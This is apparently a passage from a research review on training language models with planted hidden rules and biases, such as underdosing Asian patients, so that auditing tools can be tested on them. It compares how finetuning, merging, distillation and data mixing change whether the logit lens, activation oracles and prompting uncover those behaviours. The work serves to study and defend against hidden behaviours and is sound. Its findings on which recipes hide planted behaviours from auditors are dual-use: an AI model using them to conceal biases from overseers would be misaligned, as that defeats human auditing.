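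Here Δ is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" in the model under training, Δ₀ is the same gap in the base model, and β is a constant. Training lowers the loss by raising Δ. No other token's logit appears in the formula, whereas supervised finetuning also makes every other possible first word less probable. This may be one reason DPO damages a model's ordinary replies less, but the experiments don't test it. They do provide evidence against another explanation, that DPO helps by keeping the model close to its base. Wang and colleagues used supervised finetuning with a penalty for departing from the base model on some medical models, and those models kept hardly any more of their general ability than without the penalty.

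Each new car buyer also had to reach 95% accuracy on its rule. For the depth-4 rules, only seven of the 20 models did so with the standard settings, and the other 13 needed stronger training. The table gives each score as a percentage of the base model's. The figures for the retrained models are averages of the paper's results for the four depths.

| | Released models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
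| Knowledge | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| Chat | 85.7 | 94.1 |
| Natural reasoning | 46.7 | 88.0 |
| Freedom from activation traces | 98.6 | 99.4 |

The judge could pick out a released model's reasoning on maths problems about 77% of the time, but a retrained model's only about 55% of the time, so finetuning on one-word answers about cars had changed how the models reasoned about an unrelated subject.

The damage to chat was worse for more complex rules. Released models kept 89.6% of the base model's chat score at depth 1 and 79.6% at depth 4. So when prefilling fails on a depth-4 model, the cause could be the harder rule or the greater damage to the model.

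Fewer than 2% of the lens's words were relevant to the finetuning, so it gave little sign even that these models had trained on car advertisements. The white-box tools in Pando therefore probably didn't benefit from traces of the finetuning in the activations.

### What retraining changed in the audits

Zhong and colleagues report that the model that recommends used cars wrote nothing after the prefill "yes, because". Wang and colleagues compare a released car-buying model with a retrained one that follows the same rule about equally well. When prompted for an explanation, only the retrained model gives a reason, and the audit of the released model goes worse. Training had taught the released model to stop after one word, so its silence may be weak evidence about whether it could describe its rule.

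This pair doesn't seem to be typical. Wang and colleagues ran nine of Pando's methods on all 160 models, five times each. For each method, they tested whether the changes in the four scores predicted the change in the auditor's held-out accuracy, after allowing for tree depth.

| Method | Variation explained by the four changes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 25% | 0.0002 |
| Circuit tracing | 16% | 0.008 |
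| RelP | 14% | 0.024 |
| Prefilled explanations | 2% | 0.76 |
| Answers alone | 1% | 0.95 |

Prefilled explanations showed no sign of a link. Perhaps a less damaged model often writes a more fluent reason that is still unrelated to its rule.

The clearest link was for the logit lens, which tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and chat scores had recovered most. The result for circuit tracing could disappear when a single model was left out, and the result for RelP was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested, which was nine.

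One model shows how the logit lens can improve after retraining. The model's rule uses brand, seats and price, and in practice the model usually rejects BMWs and accepts Toyotas. Six of the ten cars given to the auditor were BMWs that the model rejected. Across all layers, brand names appeared among the logit lens's ten highest-scoring tokens for these six cars 13 times in the released model and 64 times in the retrained one. For the two BMWs that the model accepted, brand names disappeared from the lists after retraining. The auditor saw the same ten answers both times. With the released model's lists, it reported a rule based only on price in four runs out of five and predicted 56% of new answers. With the retrained model's lists, it included brand in four runs out of five, and those rules predicted 74–77%.

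This weakens one of Pando's negative results but doesn't overturn it. The logit lens may have done badly partly because the models were damaged, but a link between two improvements doesn't show that the logit lens now beats the answers alone.

The link is also only a correlation, and Wang and colleagues found a misleading one in their own data. Among the released models, six of the nine methods did better on models with higher general ability. One of the six was the auditor that sees only ten answers. A model's chat score can't affect that auditor, so something else had to explain the pattern.

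Differences between the rules explained the correlations. Pando assigns answers to a tree's leaves at random, so some trees don't need all their fields. For ten of the 20 depth-2 rules and two of the 20 depth-3 rules, a rule with a single field gave the right answer for all 100 sampled cars. Simple rules are easier to recover, and training a model to follow them damages it less. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for how well a one-field rule could do, the correlations disappeared. The logit-lens result avoids this problem because it compares two versions of a model with the same rule. It could still reflect some other effect of DPO that none of the four scores measures.

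### Planted biases in medical models

Wang and colleagues planted biases in medical models built from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models only to pick multiple-choice answers, and asked for reasoning afterwards. In half of the training cases that contained the trigger, the biased answer was medically correct. The models could have learned medicine instead of the bias if that answer had always been correct, and would have lost too much medical accuracy if it had always been wrong.

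A model counted as having an age or race bias if it picked the biased answer in at least 60% of cases with the trigger and in at most 30% of similar cases with a different kind of patient. The base model already picks those answers 23–24% of the time, so the 30% limit allows only a small increase. For the gender bias, the limits were 75% and 5%. Of 603 candidates, 163 passed.

| Planted bias | Models | Share of biased answers whose reasoning uses the bias |
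|---|---|---|
| Lower doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis diagnoses for women | 59 | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | 9% |

Without white-box tools, the auditor scored highest (out of 5) on the race bias and lowest on the age bias. It did better on models that mentioned their bias more often in their reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Much of this correlation may come from differences between the three biases, since race is high on both measures and age is low on both. Still, the correlation fits the obvious explanation that the auditor read about the bias in the model's reasoning.

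Two of the paper's audits show how white-box tools could help in auditing for racial bias and how steering towards honesty could do harm in auditing for age bias. One model with the racial bias chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. The auditor without tools reported only unsound medical advice. With the Jacobian lens, the variant of the logit lens that J-Miner also used, the auditor saw words such as "Asians", "ethnicity" and "minimal" and correctly reported underdosing. The auditor's average score for that model rose from 3.44 without tools to 4.44 with the lens.

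When steered, a model with the age bias claimed that a patient was taking lithium, although the case mentioned a different drug. The auditor suspected a bias towards prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder, spent a whole run on that idea, and never tested the patient's age in any run. The auditor's score fell from 3.11 to 1.

The black-box audits could probably have gone better, because the auditor used on average only 3.4 of its 15 turns. The white-box tools were therefore compared with an auditor that had asked few questions.

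Less damaged models also weren't consistently easier to audit. Among the models with a racial bias, those with higher medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, both in their reasoning and through the Jacobian lens. Among the models with a gender bias, the lens revealed less in those with higher chat scores. A researcher therefore can't correct an audit result by assuming that damage always makes auditing easier or always makes it harder.

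### Merging a test model with its base model

One way to reduce the damage is to undo part of the finetuning. Wang and colleagues take a weighted average of the weights before and after it:

W(q) = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W₁

Here W₀ is a weight matrix in the base model and W₁ is the same matrix after finetuning. With a low-rank adapter, this is the same as scaling the adapter by q. An auditor can also scale the adapter to check whether a rule is in the weights.

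The method works if the planted behaviour survives while the damage shrinks. In one model with an age bias, biased answers were about as common at q = 0.8 as after the full update, but fell below the 60% threshold at q = 0.6 and lower. Across the range of merges, moving towards the base model raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the base model's and natural reasoning from 91% to 100%. The race and gender biases persisted fairly well down to q = 0.6, so the right value of q has to be found by testing each model.

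Averaged over all the scores, the merged models were slightly closer to the base model than the other models were for each bias. For the age bias they scored 0.970, compared with 0.958 for DPO without merging, and the differences for race and gender were smaller. Only 58 of the 315 merged candidates showed their bias reliably enough to count, compared with 34 of the 72 unmerged DPO models. Merging needs no further training, but researchers should expect to discard most of the merged models.

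### The same behaviour trained in seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, varied the training recipe much more widely. They used three harmless behaviours: one group of models has learned eight false facts about baking cakes, another keeps mentioning Italian dishes when the subject is food, and a third brings up submarines whenever the subject is military. They built the models from OLMo2-1B, whose training data are public, and gemma-3-1b-it.

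| What the model trained on | Versions |
|---|---|
| Conversations showing the behaviour | With and without unrelated data |
| Documents describing or implying it | With and without unrelated data |
| Pairs of replies, using DPO, with the one showing the behaviour preferred | With and without unrelated data |
| OLMo's original DPO data, altered to include the behaviour | One |

In the last recipe, the model learns the behaviour during its normal chat training, as a deployed model might. The other six add the behaviour to a finished model.

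A model that shows a behaviour more often is presumably easier to audit, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions showed the behaviour about equally often. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the rate for the version with altered original data. On unrelated prompts, they showed the behaviour 0.14% of the time on average.

Even so, the white-box results differed greatly between training recipes. An investigator model using an activation oracle identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in models that had learned it during their normal chat training. The ranking of the other recipes often changed with the behaviour, the tool or the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, though Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake facts. Using a language model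 to write new training data for the submarine behaviour made that behaviour harder to find under the same recipe.

They also made 96 models by distillation, each time training a clean model of the other type on conversations written by a model that already had the behaviour. The oracle's average success fell to 16.3% for students of trained models, and to 6.0% for students of models that had learned the behaviour through added DPO training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that artificial training data gives a model an unnatural style, and that a student avoids this style by learning from its teacher's ordinary replies. Making harder test models this way takes little compute, since the normal chat training doesn't have to be repeated.

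Wang and colleagues got a different result when they applied the logit lens to 19 of the OLMo models. Applied to a model's own activations, without subtracting the base model's, the lens gave higher probabilities to words related to the behaviour in DPO models than in models trained with supervised finetuning. If one model of each kind were picked at random, the DPO model would score higher 96% of the time. However, the probabilities were tiny. For submarines, relevant words received at most 0.09% in DPO models and at most 0.016% in the others.

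For submarines, a researcher who tested only the model that learned the behaviour during its normal chat training would therefore get an unusually poor result from the oracle and an unusually good one from the logit lens. The researcher would learn little from either result about how the tools perform on models in general. These models have only about one billion parameters, and none learned a decision rule like the car buyer's, so the size of the effect could differ in larger models or in models that learned such a rule.

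### Whether to mix in unrelated data

Several of these studies mixed ordinary text or conversations into the training data to try to make the test models more realistic. Their results seem to conflict.

| Study | What it mixed in, per part of behaviour data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | Web text, from a tenth of a part upwards | Weaker activation traces |
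| Wang and colleagues, medical models | One part chat data | Less natural reasoning in all six comparisons |
| Szablewski and colleagues | One part unrelated data | Oracle accuracy fell in two comparisons, rose in two and barely changed in four |
| Zhong and colleagues | A quarter part web text or chat data | No clear benefit for white-box tools |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used models that had learned false facts from documents, which leave strong traces. The medical models had almost no traces even without mixing, so mixing couldn't reduce them much. Mixing doesn't always reduce the traces of false facts either. In Wang and colleagues' tests of OLMo models that had learned cake facts from documents, about 25% of the lens's words were relevant with mixing and 23% without.

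The loss of natural reasoning came from the chat data. Models trained on the chat data alone, with no medical bias, scored about as badly. One dataset contained many bulleted lists, and the share of reasoning with bullets rose from 1.5% in the base model to 11.1% after training on it. The other was terse, and models trained on it wrote half as many lines as the base model. But the chat data improved medical accuracy in four of the six comparisons. Mixing in replies written by the base model might keep that improvement without changing the style.

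Pando's experiment with mixing in chat data or web text was meant to help tools such as sparse autoencoders, which researchers fit to a model before it is finetuned. But the mixing seems to have made the damage to the models worse, so the experiment wasn't a good test of whether these tools work better on less damaged models. Wang and colleagues checked one mixed model of each kind at depths 1 to 3. Chat scores were 19–23% below the base model's with chat data and 37–38% below with web text, compared with 10–15% below for models trained without mixing.

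In Pando's experiment with web text mixed in, the logit lens reached 82.8% accuracy and the answers alone reached 78.4%, a gap about as large as RelP's in the main experiment. This could be chance, since the averages cover only 60 models. But if the gap is real, it fits badly with the idea that the logit lens works best on models with good chat scores.

On this evidence, a researcher should look for activation traces first, mix in other data only if they find traces, and then check the model's reasoning again.

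### A checklist for a test model

The checks below combine Wang and colleagues' scores with the matching that Szablewski and colleagues recommend. A good result doesn't prove that a model is realistic. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers could train for the scores without making the model more realistic, and nobody has shown that improving a score changes how well an auditing method works. It is therefore safer to test each method on models from several recipes and run every check on each model.

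| Check | How to do it | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accuracy | Test the model on new inputs, and match the accuracy of all the models in the comparison | A method may seem to fail because the model hardly learned the rule |
| Behaviour without the trigger | Change only the trigger, such as the patient's race, and ask again | The model may have learned to give the same answer to everyone |
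| General ability | Compare knowledge, chat and any specialist skills with the base model's | A damaged model may be unable to answer an auditor's questions properly |
| Natural reasoning | See whether a judge can tell the model's reasoning from the base model's | Prompting may look weaker or stronger than it would on a deployed model |
| Activation traces | Apply the activation difference lens to unrelated text | A white-box tool may succeed just by picking up the subject of the training data |
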